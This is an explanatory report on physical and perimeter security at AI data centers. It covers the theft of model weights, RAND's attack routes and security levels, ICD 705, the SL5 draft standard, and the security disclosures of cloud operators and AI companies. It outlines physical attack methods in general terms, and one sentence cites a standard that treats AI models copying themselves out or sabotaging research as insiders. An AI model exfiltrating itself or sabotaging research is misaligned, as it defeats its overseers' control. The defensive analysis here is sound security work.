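# Physical access control and perimeter security at AI data centers

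## What an intruder inside an AI data center could do

An AI data center is a building full of specialized computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The computers stand in racks in large rooms called data halls. Physical access control limits who can enter the building and each of its rooms. Perimeter security aims to keep people off the surrounding site, or at least to detect anyone who crosses its edge. Banks, nuclear plants, intelligence agencies and ordinary data centers have long used both. An AI data center is unusual because an intruder could leave with a copy of a model that may have cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody could take that copy back.

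### Model weights and where the copies sit

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, singled out weights for protection because they are the end product of all the spending on data, research and processor time. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. According to the report, a thief with the weights would need only processors and the model's architecture, or internal layout. Processors to run the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

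A model's safeguards do little once its weights are stolen. Many of them are built into the weights, and an adversary with the weights could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version at scale, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. The developer could no longer monitor how people used that copy or shut it off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

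The weights of the most capable models take up terabytes, which makes them easier to guard than most secrets. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls them uniquely defensible because nobody can memorize them or read them out over the phone, and moving them unseen is hard. By contrast, some research know-how can escape through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

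The size of a model's weights is mainly an obstacle to a thief who works over a network. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a thief who has already broken into a server and must still send the whole file out through its network connection. The paper excludes the physical insider, who could copy the weights to a USB drive that holds several terabytes and fits in a pocket.

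The lasting copy of the weights is on storage drives, where the company can keep it encrypted. To run the model, a server copies the weights from storage, often through its main memory, into the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. A terabyte-sized model is too large for one ordinary accelerator's memory, so the server splits it across several. Memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but not instantly, and RAND notes that attackers can sometimes recover remnants such as encryption keys.

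The weights are unencrypted inside the accelerator while it computes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that works with AI companies and data center operators, calls for tamper protection there. It also notes that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attack from the threats their protections cover, so for now walls, locks and guards have to prevent such attacks. There are usually several copies of the weights to guard, because training, everyday use, later adjustment of the model and research into its inner workings all require direct access to them.

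### Who runs the building

An AI company may run its own data center, rent computing from a hyperscaler (a company such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon that operates very large cloud data centers), or put its own equipment in a colocation site, where a landlord rents space to several customers. In a colocation building, the landlord typically controls the fence, gate and lobby, while the customer controls its own cage and racks. A weakness can easily go unaddressed because each party leaves it to the other. In *Why data centers are high-value targets for cyber attacks*, the law firm A&O Shearman found that operators asked about cybersecurity tend to talk about the tenant's responsibility, which the firm calls only half the story. IAPS puts vulnerabilities with divided responsibility among the most urgent to fix.

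No federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for people with access to AI data centers, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a think tank. FedRAMP, the government's cloud program, sets physical security rules for federal AI systems in the commercial cloud, but those rules don't cover most private operators of critical infrastructure.

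### What physical presence makes possible

RAND judges that an attacker who can touch a system can usually get meaningful access to the information on it. The crudest way is to steal a drive from a rack or take a discarded one that nobody wiped. If the drive is encrypted, the thief also needs the key, so keys, passwords and administrators' laptops are worth stealing too.

An intruder can also attach a small device to a computer. Long after the intruder has left, the device can record what a legitimate user types or give someone elsewhere control of the machine. RAND found cables with such a device hidden inside on sale for $180. At the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Because of such devices, RAND considers encryption alone insufficient against someone with physical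 access.

An intruder could also steal data just by getting near electronic equipment, which gives off faint electrical, radio and acoustic signals. Researchers have used such signals to extract decryption keys from outside the room, with equipment that cost $3,000. Many experts think a full set of model weights is far too large to leak this way, but a key is tiny by comparison.

An intruder could also damage the site. Sheprak (2026) writes in *The Looming Threat Landscape for Data Centers* that a cut cable or a broken transformer can halt a site as effectively as a digital breach, and sometimes faster. An accident in 2021 shows the possible scale. According to War on the Rocks, a fire that began with an equipment failure at an OVHcloud data center in France took about 3.6 million websites offline. An attacker may not have to enter the site at all. The American Security Project points to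 attacks on upstream water and power supplies, and to the Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026.

Thieves usually steal hardware to resell it, and much of this theft happens in transit. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that the risk management firm Overhaul has tracked more than $150 million in lost AI cargo. Inside a data center, anyone with an inventory can discover that a chip is missing, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chip theft as probably much easier to prevent than weight theft.

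An intruder who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft. Sabotage is usually noticed, and an operator with spare capacity elsewhere can recover from it. Which threat a company plans for affects how it builds. Thiergart and colleagues start from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for highly classified intelligence, but apply different requirements from it depending on whether the company fears only the theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well.

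### RAND's physical attack routes

RAND compiled 38 ways in which attackers could go about stealing weights, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority. Seven involve unauthorized physical access:

- Direct physical access to sensitive systems. The intruder breaks in, talks past the front desk, or impersonates an employee or client. Cleaning and maintenance work can provide genuine permission to enter, even when it has nothing to do with the computers.
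- Malicious placement of portable devices. The attacker leaves a USB drive or similar item where an employee will find it and plug it in. RAND traces the 2008 infection of US Defense Department computers to a device found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East.
- Physical access to devices in other locations, such as a laptop in an employee's home or hotel room.
- Evasion of physical access control systems. Cameras, alarms and electronic locks are themselves computers, with flaws of their own. One group of activists got into hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by the company Verkada, including live feeds and archives.
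- Penetration of physical hardware security, meaning the protections built into devices that store keys. RAND considers this difficult but within the reach of skilled states.
- Armed break-in, by trained people who are ready to use violence. RAND's example is a Chicago data center where robbers overpowered the guard, in the fourth break-in there in two years.
- Military takeover. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers forced their way into data centers across the country.

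RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked for estimates of how feasible each route was for different attackers. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers on physical access varied widely, so any ranking of these seven routes by likelihood is weakly supported.

### How common physical attacks are

Remote attacks are far more common than physical ones. Software vulnerabilities alone were the starting point for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), ahead of stolen passwords. RAND cites a set of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, almost 12% of which involved some physical element, but cautions that the source may define "physical element" differently than RAND does.

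The definition probably matters a good deal, because another count is much lower. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) lists 33 physical attacks among 3,155 US data compromises in 2024, about 1%, and 34 among 1,732 in the first half of 2025, about 2%. The center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025) defines a physical attack as compromising data through a physical act, and counts honest mistakes separately. This count could still miss many physical attacks, because 69% of breach notices in early 2025 gave no root cause (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both counts put physical attacks in the minority, but they cover data breaches across the whole economy, so they are weak evidence of the odds at a building that holds a leading AI model.

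In a survey cited by the American Security Project, however, 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. The survey measures concern, and no incident count in this report supports the ranking.

The case for physical security depends more on how attackers respond to strong network defenses than on how often physical intrusions happen. Thiergart and colleagues want the most sensitive systems cut off from outside networks, with a physical limit on how much data can leave the area where the weights are. Those measures would leave a remote thief with few options and make sending a person to the machine the obvious alternative. The standard precedent is the Stuxnet operation against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems were isolated, and Yahoo News reported in 2019 that a mechanic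 had carried the malicious software in on a USB device. The public record may also be missing the most serious cases. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it is a reason not to conclude much from the absence of known cases.

### Who the attackers are

Opportunists are the easiest attackers to stop because they enter only if they find a door open. Thieves plan further ahead. They want equipment they can sell and have little use for model weights.

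Protesters mostly want attention or delay. Sheprak describes protesters blocking access roads and trying to occupy sites, often nonviolently. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes nationwide US protests against data centers in July 2026. A few people have gone much further and launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, according to the American Security Project.

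An insider has legitimate access and misuses it. It is hard to say how often this happens. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as those by outsiders, but Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes only 3% of breaches to misuse of privileges. It attributes 61% to system intrusion, its term for complex hacking attacks. Part of the gap may come from counting careless employees as insiders, since RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. RAND's experts still generally agreed that malicious insiders are a significant source of risk. Someone recruiting an insider can hide their identity and motive. For example, they could tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a small favor will help slow it down.

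State intelligence services are the most capable attackers. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND also grades attackers on a scale, which it matches with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The types overlap because a state can anonymously hire local criminals to break in, at almost no risk to itself. A guard who catches a burglar with a drive may therefore have no way of knowing whether a state hired him.

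### Deter, detect, delay, respond

Physical protection has four functions. Lighting, fences, visible guards and the prospect of prison deter people from trying to break in. Sensors, cameras and alert staff detect those who try anyway. Walls and locked doors delay them. Guards respond in large enough numbers to stop them.

An unobserved intruder can take all night to cut through a strong door, and an alarm with no guards to respond to it produces only a recording. The delay a barrier provides therefore counts only from the moment of detection, and it has to last until the guards arrive.

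Operators arrange these functions in layers, typically a fence, then the building's outer wall, the data hall, the cage and the rack. Thiergart and colleagues value outer layers for raising the chance of detecting intruders before they reach the protected area. One layer can also compensate when another fails, provided they fail independently. If one stolen badge opens every door from the gate to the rack, the operator in effect has a single layer. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that some former officials, lawyers and industry figures want data center security to be closer to that of nuclear plants.

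How much time guards have to respond depends on what the intruder came to do. A thief still has to carry the stolen drive or chip out, so guards can make the arrest at the gate. They have to stop a saboteur before the damage is done. Someone planting a device succeeds if they walk away unnoticed, and after that only a search of the equipment can find it. Insiders are harder to stop because their badges open the doors, so the barriers don't delay them or trigger an alarm. Catching them depends on a person or a monitoring system detecting that they are doing something they aren't authorized to do.

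## Setting the required level of protection

The number of doors, guards and checks a data center needs depends on whom it has to keep out, so an operator has to decide which attackers the site must withstand before choosing any controls. A guarded lobby and a badge reader will turn away most burglars, but they do little against an intelligence service that has recruited one of the technicians.

The required level of protection depends mainly on how much harm a stolen model could do. RAND says that assessing this harm is a young field, and suggests that a company could apply strict measures by default to a potentially risky model that has not yet been assessed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding its own copies no longer keeps the weights secret.

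The operator has to apply the chosen level of protection to every copy of the weights. Guarding one data center heavily achieves little if a second copy sits in an ordinary one. Strong network security doesn't make up for weak physical security either, because a thief needs only one route that works.

### RAND's five levels

RAND built its security levels from its experts' estimates, which rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack route was for each of five classes of attacker. It put the defense against a route at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route, and revised each level's list of defenses over several rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the defenses of the levels below it.

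| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical controls at the data center |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The main copies are in a standard cloud provider's data center, which has guards and other measures to keep people away from the servers |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for easy targets | Guards admit only authorized people, and staff restrict and log visits; standard cloud data centers meet the guarding requirement |
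| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | At least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders (e.g. hourly) and thorough searches for unauthorized devices (e.g. monthly); break-in tests |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Guards and electronic systems on every route, so that not even a pair of people can enter without further approval; paper and electronic records of every entry; no digital devices in or near the protected area |
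| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards and electronic systems at all times; nobody alone with the system, even if authorized; frequent, rigorous inspection of equipment (e.g. weekly) |

A company can reach the first two levels by renting from a large cloud provider. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a separate guide, calls for roughly the same measures: badges and biometrics, guards, and camera footage and entry logs kept for 90 days. It also calls for more than one proof of identity at the doors of critical areas.

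SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to an SL2 system. Its physical requirements are also the first that are specific enough to check by walking from the street to the racks and counting the barriers. The AI company has to provide the security itself or hire a high-end security firm, so in a colocation building it can't just rely on the landlord's guards.

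The sweeps limit how long an undetected intrusion can last. With monthly sweeps, a planted recorder could work for up to a month before anyone finds it. Weekly inspections at SL5 would cut that to a week, provided the inspectors recognize signs of tampering. RAND wants them to look for drill holes and replaced cables as well as obvious foreign devices.

Physical controls can also replace some digital ones. RAND would let engineers at an SL3 site work freely with the weights on a computer cut off from all networks, if security staff can keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room. It would limit this access to 50 people. The arrangement costs more than a restricted software interface and is harder to scale, but it suits research that needs the full weights.

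At SL4 an operator has to assume that two insiders may be working together, so even two authorized people need someone else's approval to enter. The protected area can be anything from a single machine to a whole data center. A smaller area has fewer doors to guard, but more of the company's ordinary work then has to pass through its tightly restricted connections. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, and it rules out any cloud arrangement that doesn't give the company's hardware at least its own room.

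The same intelligence service can be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how much priority it gives the operation. RAND's SL4 covers operations that leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful they treat as top priorities. An operator choosing between the two levels therefore has to guess how much a foreign government wants its model, and that may change when the model improves.

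RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each one separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails the test. The count includes digital defenses, so the layers don't all have to be physical.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. They disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents its lists as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard.

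### What ordinary standards and audits ask

Most data centers already follow some security standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that is mandatory for many federal systems and contractors. Commercial customers more often ask for certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a service provider's controls.

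SP 800-53 leaves many of the important choices to the organization using it. One control calls for access control vestibules, or mantraps, at locations the organization chooses. A company could install them at every data hall or only at the main entrance, and in either case say it had applied the control. Another control restricts unescorted access, but lets the organization choose whether to require a security clearance, a formal authorization, a need for access or something else it defines.

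Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay on this catalog, a document that fills in the catalog's blanks and adds guidance. The overlay requires mantraps at every entry to and exit from the protected zones. Only people with the highest of five private clearance levels may enter unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present. A commercial operator may already use the same controls, but under the overlay it has much less freedom to choose an easy version of them.

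The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a site that trains leading models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but none was designed for AI training. The physical gap it identified is that current data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against signals leaking from electronic equipment outside classified sites. Without standards designed for AI, operators have to treat an AI site like any other data center or improvise controls. The foundation recommends starting with NIST's set of controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay for AI.

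A customer therefore can't use a clean audit to determine which RAND level a building meets. The audit may show that the operator has controls and follows them, but the standard probably wasn't written with attacks by a state agency in mind.

Even a demanding requirement can fail if the specification is careless. The Security Industry Association (2025) found that data center specifications often come from other industries or older sites. It describes cameras mounted 18 feet up and expected to recognize faces, and license plate readers set at angles that prevent them from reading plates. Some perimeter systems weren't working when the data center opened, so the owners had to rely on temporary measures.

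### ICD 705 and the classified model

For SL5, the highest level, RAND calls for sites to have protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence held in a SCIF, a room or building accredited for such material. ICD 705, a 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and its accompanying technical standards set the rules for SCIFs.

ICD 705 governs the construction, use and approval of sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Its standards cover walls, locks, alarms, soundproofing and protection against leaking signals. A room becomes a SCIF only after a government authority outside the project accredits the finished facility as a whole.

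The directive also relies on "security in depth", its term for outer layers that help staff detect an intruder early. RAND's idea of independent layers is stricter because each layer has to keep the weights safe on its own.

Sensors must cover every entry point of the room and detect movement inside. How quickly guards have to respond to an alarm depends on how the secrets are stored. Thiergart and colleagues give a limit of 5 minutes for open storage, where material is accessible outside a locked container. They give 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock the material in government-approved containers before leaving the room unoccupied. The longer limit makes sense if an intruder would also have to break into the container.

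A running data hall looks much more like open storage, because staff can't lock thousands of servers in safes at the end of the day. Five minutes is therefore the more sensible figure to plan for.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something companies can build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, data center operators and chip suppliers. When the task force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, its technical group alone had 100 members.

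The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A company couldn't construct a suitable building or obtain specially designed chips in six months, so Version 0.1 focuses on work that takes years and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

The draft mainly considers a company close to automating AI research completely. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that point, a model's most valuable use may be helping the company build the next one. A rival state would have reason to steal or sabotage the model. The draft covers the weights, the research and software behind them, and the data going into and out of the models. It also treats AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as a kind of insider, though version 0.1 has no measures specifically against them.

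The physical plan divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Red Zones contain every machine and workstation with network access to the protected information, and they follow ICD 705 construction standards. Black Zones have no network path to that information, even if they are in the same building. An office in San Francisco where researchers connect to the protected network would also have to be a Red Zone and meet those standards, even if the data center is far away.

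The machines that handle the weights directly sit in smaller "weight enclaves" inside the protected network. Each enclave must be in a single facility. Transfers too large for the enclave's limit on outgoing data have to travel on encrypted physical media, which staff would then have to protect in transit.

Thiergart and colleagues substantially changed one part of the ICD 705 system by having the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility, where a SCIF would need government approval. RAND doesn't require government accreditation for SL5 either. Accrediting its own site saves a company from waiting for an agency that may have no authority over a private AI site, but the person certifying the building works for the company that wants to use it. The task force lists the value of such self-certification as an open question.

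The standard also doesn't yet specify whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much shielding the racks need. Those choices greatly affect the cost of a site, and a company starting construction now would have to make them before the standard specifies them.

### Whether SCIF rules fit an AI data center

Some ICD 705 rules make most sense in rooms where people read and discuss secrets. Soundproof walls are useful around researchers talking about a new algorithm, but they don't help prevent the theft of terabytes of weights. An AI data hall is a very large industrial space, with cooling, power and fire suppression systems that pass through its walls. Every opening for a pipe, duct or cable has to preserve the secure boundary. Several zones may share the same cooling plant, and the task force hasn't decided how to isolate those zones from one another.

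Constant repairs make this harder. In a hall with thousands of machines, some will usually need attention, and the people who know how to fix them may work for a supplier. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest private clearance needs a fully cleared escort for the entire visit. Under RAND's SL5 rules, staff can't make an exception when a system is down, such as by connecting an outside device to diagnose it. Idle AI chips are expensive, so managers would be under pressure to relax the rules while outside technicians are in the room.

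The staffing rules of classified programs may fit AI companies even worse. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security* that US clearances take too long for these companies and that many of their technical staff aren't US citizens. She also argued that dividing information into compartments, as secret programs do, would slow research too much, and she doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site.

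Her answer was to reuse what the government already has, adapt it where possible and invent the rest. The SL5 draft follows that approach. It allows secure offices away from the data center, replaces government clearances with private vetting, and takes only the parts of ICD 705 that match the threat a company is planning for. It reserves the most heavily shielded racks for systems that process the protected models. Thiergart and colleagues expect that ICD 705 may need an update and an addition written for AI data centers.

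Work on such an addition has started. The program of a July 2026 NIST workshop included a talk by the task force's Luis Cosio on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 that covers secure work areas and protection against signal leakage at AI data centers (NIST, 2026). Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay at the same event.

This reply is stronger for constructing buildings than for vetting people. Engineers can design a cooling system around a secure wall if they know about the wall early enough, and enclaves can confine the most expensive measures to a smaller area. But a company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, because it lacks a government's investigative powers and intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but still ask whether it is enough. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes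 a national program to develop facility, personnel and technical security together, so that the government and industry would have the option of SL5 if they needed it.

### What companies have promised and reached

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that tie stronger protection to more capable models. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. These frameworks often define a level of protection by the attackers a company should be able to withstand. When RAND examined them in 2024, they had no concrete plans for the security measures, so a company could promise to resist a certain kind of attacker without committing to a particular number of checkpoints or guards.

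Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The leaders' participation shows that the companies take the question seriously, though it doesn't commit either company to building an SL5 site.

Companies don't publish which RAND level they have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some others much further behind. This was her informal judgment from working with the companies. It covered security as a whole, so a company's physical security could have been ahead of or behind its network security. RAND wrote a year earlier that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the task force's 2028/2029 target implies that this was still true in March 2026.

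Data center operators more generally have been raising their requirements. AFCOM, a data center trade association, cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements over the previous 12 to 24 months. The most common changes included more surveillance, stricter vetting of contractors and stronger perimeters. The 84% figure does not measure how strict the new requirements are.

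### The federal standard in progress

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. In July 2026, NIST published a first draft of SP 800-239, a contribution to those standards, and accepted comments until September 25. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, identify threats to the computing environment and recommend basic protections for it. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls and the staff to a related initiative.

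SP 800-239 therefore doesn't specify the required fence height or number of guards. Physical requirements may come from the wider framework that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is developing. Bennett Tomlinson, one of the draft's two authors, presented that framework at the July workshop, where RAND also presented a standard for SL3. A finished SL3 standard could help more companies in the near term than one for SL5, because Thiergart estimated that most of them were just below SL3.

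SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version could still be included in federal contracts, as SP 800-53 was. AI companies might then have to follow it to get government customers, but those that sell only to the public could still choose their own level of protection.

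## What cloud operators and AI companies say they do

An AI company that rents computing from a hyperscaler relies on the hyperscaler's fences, guards and doors. RAND considers the guarding at a standard cloud data center good enough for its two lowest security levels, so anything stricter has to build on what the big operators already do. Google, Microsoft and Amazon publish general accounts of their physical security. AI companies have disclosed much less about the sites where their own models run.

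### From the road to the rack at Google

Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* lists six layers of physical security. The outermost layer consists of signs and a fence at the property boundary. Inside it is a secure perimeter with an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier and guards who patrol around the clock. Thermal cameras with overlapping views help the guards watch the perimeter at night. To enter the building, a technician goes through several checkpoints, with an ID badge and an iris scan. Google restricts the server floor further and requires more than one proof of identity there.

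Four of the six layers Google counts are boundaries a person must cross to reach the machines. The other two are the security operations center, where staff monitor the site, and a room where they destroy old storage devices. Four boundaries appear to exceed RAND's SL3 minimum of two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints, provided Google controls every other path to the machines equally well.

Wong (2020), who worked for Google, describes the doors in more detail in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, written for the company's blog after a visit. Every access point has a badge reader, which checks whether the person has permission to go farther. At some layers the person then steps into a circle lock, a tubular doorway that holds one person at a time and scans their eyes. A door has to close before the next person can badge in, and the system alerts guards if the door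 stays open too long.

Google physically isolates its loading dock from the rest of the data center. Trucks need approval to reach the dock, and a guard has to be present for every shipment. Google tracks each hard drive by barcode from purchase to destruction, which should reveal if a drive is stolen but not if it is copied. Google (2024) also plans for attackers who already have legitimate access to the server floor.

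### Microsoft's checks on the way in and out

At Microsoft, a technician needs approval before arriving, which requires a business need and lasts for a limited period. A tall steel and concrete fence surrounds the site, with cameras at the gates and bollards or similar barriers protecting the building. Guards who have passed background checks staff the entrance. Beyond it, the technician must pass two-factor authentication with biometrics and can then enter only the approved areas. Highly sensitive areas require another two-factor check.

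Microsoft says guards use full-body metal detection to screen people entering and leaving the server floor. The company allows only approved devices onto the floor, and cameras watch the front and back of every rack. Technicians pass through one more checkpoint before leaving the building.

These exit checks may be more useful than the fence for protecting model weights, because they give guards a chance to find a pocket-sized drive on an insider whose badge opens every door. Microsoft doesn't publish how often its screening catches objects that small.

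Microsoft keeps video for at least 90 days, the period in RAND's baseline guide, unless local law requires otherwise. That may be long enough to investigate a missing server, but a company that learns six months later that its model weights were stolen may find that the footage is gone.

Microsoft says it reviews its access lists every quarter and removes people's access immediately when they leave or change jobs. The quarterly review therefore mainly catches permissions that should have ended but didn't. When a door alarm goes off, live video of the door appears in the control room, where a supervisor uses nearby cameras to guide whoever responds. Staff write a report on each security event and try to identify its cause.

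### How Amazon, Meta and Equinix differ

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the most detail about its server room doors. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, people must pass multi-factor authentication to enter and badge again to leave. An alarm sounds if someone forces a door, holds it open, enters without authenticating or leaves without badging. AWS sends these alarms to security operations centers that work around the clock. Because people badge out as well as in, investigators can tell how long each person was inside.

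AWS is vaguer about the perimeter. Its *Perimeter Layer* says that features such as guards, fencing and intrusion detection vary by location. Fortune (2015) reported from an Amazon conference that the outer fence was either crash-rated or backed by concrete barriers, but AWS doesn't currently say that every site has this. It also gives no retention period for video, saying only that retention follows legal and compliance requirements.

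An operator's security overviews may leave out some of its controls. AWS's overviews of data center security don't mention biometrics, but its *Nitro System security in context*, a technical document about its servers, lists biometric authentication among the controls at the perimeter and building entrances. Some claims are too vague to assess. AWS's *Data Layer* says the company's servers can warn employees of attempts to remove data and that a breach automatically disables the server, but it doesn't explain what counts as an attempt or how the mechanism works.

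Only US citizens may enter data centers in GovCloud, a separate part of AWS. As of February 2026, Anthropic offered versions of its Claude models in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user there needs at least a Secret clearance, but Anthropic doesn't describe the rules for technicians who enter the buildings.

Meta has 32 data centers of its own but publishes much less about their physical security than Google, Microsoft and Amazon do. Meta's *Infrastructure Explained* (2026) says that physical security "might include" cameras and access controls, but it is describing data centers in general and doesn't commit Meta to any specific measures. Meta's job advertisement for a *Global Security Area Manager* shows that the company has on-site security teams. Google, Microsoft and Amazon may publish more because they sell cloud services to customers who ask about security.

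In a colocation building, technicians from several companies may have good reasons to be in the same hall, so keeping strangers out of the building isn't enough. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023* (2023) says that all the company's sites use cameras, motion sensors and additional biometric scanners inside, so that visitors reach only the equipment they have permission to access. Vantage Data Centers (2021) described a gate and guards as the first layer, but said only that there "may" also be a system to detect intruders at the perimeter. A tenant who needs such a system should have it written into the contract.

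### Who guards a rented campus

A leading AI company's models may run in buildings that belong to several operators. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among Anthropic's computing providers. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centers through May 2029. OpenAI runs its products on outside clouds and is also developing and operating its own large campuses through its Stargate program, according to its job advertisement *Facilities Operations Manager*.

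At a hyperscaler's data center, the hyperscaler provides the guards. At campuses built for a single AI company, responsibility for security can be split between the company and an operating partner. Anthropic's *Lead, Data Center Security Delivery (Construction to Operations)*, another job advertisement, describes several campuses under construction at once, each of which Anthropic will hand over to a partner. The partner runs the finished site and must have a guard force in place. Before the site goes live, an Anthropic employee checks that the guards are there, the security systems work and the partner is meeting its contract, and can withhold the security sign-off.

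The guards may work for yet another company. Anthropic's *Country Lead Data Center Security* calls for its security lead in Australia to coordinate with site operators and contract guard forces. In North America, the company's regional lead manages outside guard companies at both owned and colocation sites, according to *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)*. A guard who responds to an alarm therefore might not be employed directly by the company whose model weights are inside. The AI company then influences security mainly through the contract, inspections and the right to refuse a site that isn't ready.

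Inspections and contracts leave open the risk from a provider's own employees. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that an AI company's weights can be no safer than its computing provider makes them. ASL-3, the level of protection Anthropic applies to its more capable models, is supposed to stop corporate espionage teams. But Habryka argued that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines if an executive supported it.

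Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to its cloud environments and makes no exceptions for them. The disagreement then became about who counts as an insider. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. One of Clinton's colleagues thought this definition included people at the cloud providers and considered Habryka's scenario out of scope. Habryka thought "insider" should mean someone who works for Anthropic.

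Corporate theft of this kind is probably unlikely. Habryka himself put the chance at about 6% that any of the three providers would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year, and Clinton's colleague thought their executives were unlikely to approve one, at least until AI becomes far more capable. But the definition also matters in a much more ordinary case, where a foreign state has recruited a provider's technician. The colleague had understood sophisticated insiders to be people authorized to access the weights, and guessed that others with access to the machines would find the weights hard to extract. Anthropic's written definition is broader, so it could include the technician among the insiders ASL-3 isn't meant to stop.

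### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security. The company had begun doing so the previous year, but sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and weren't a response to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

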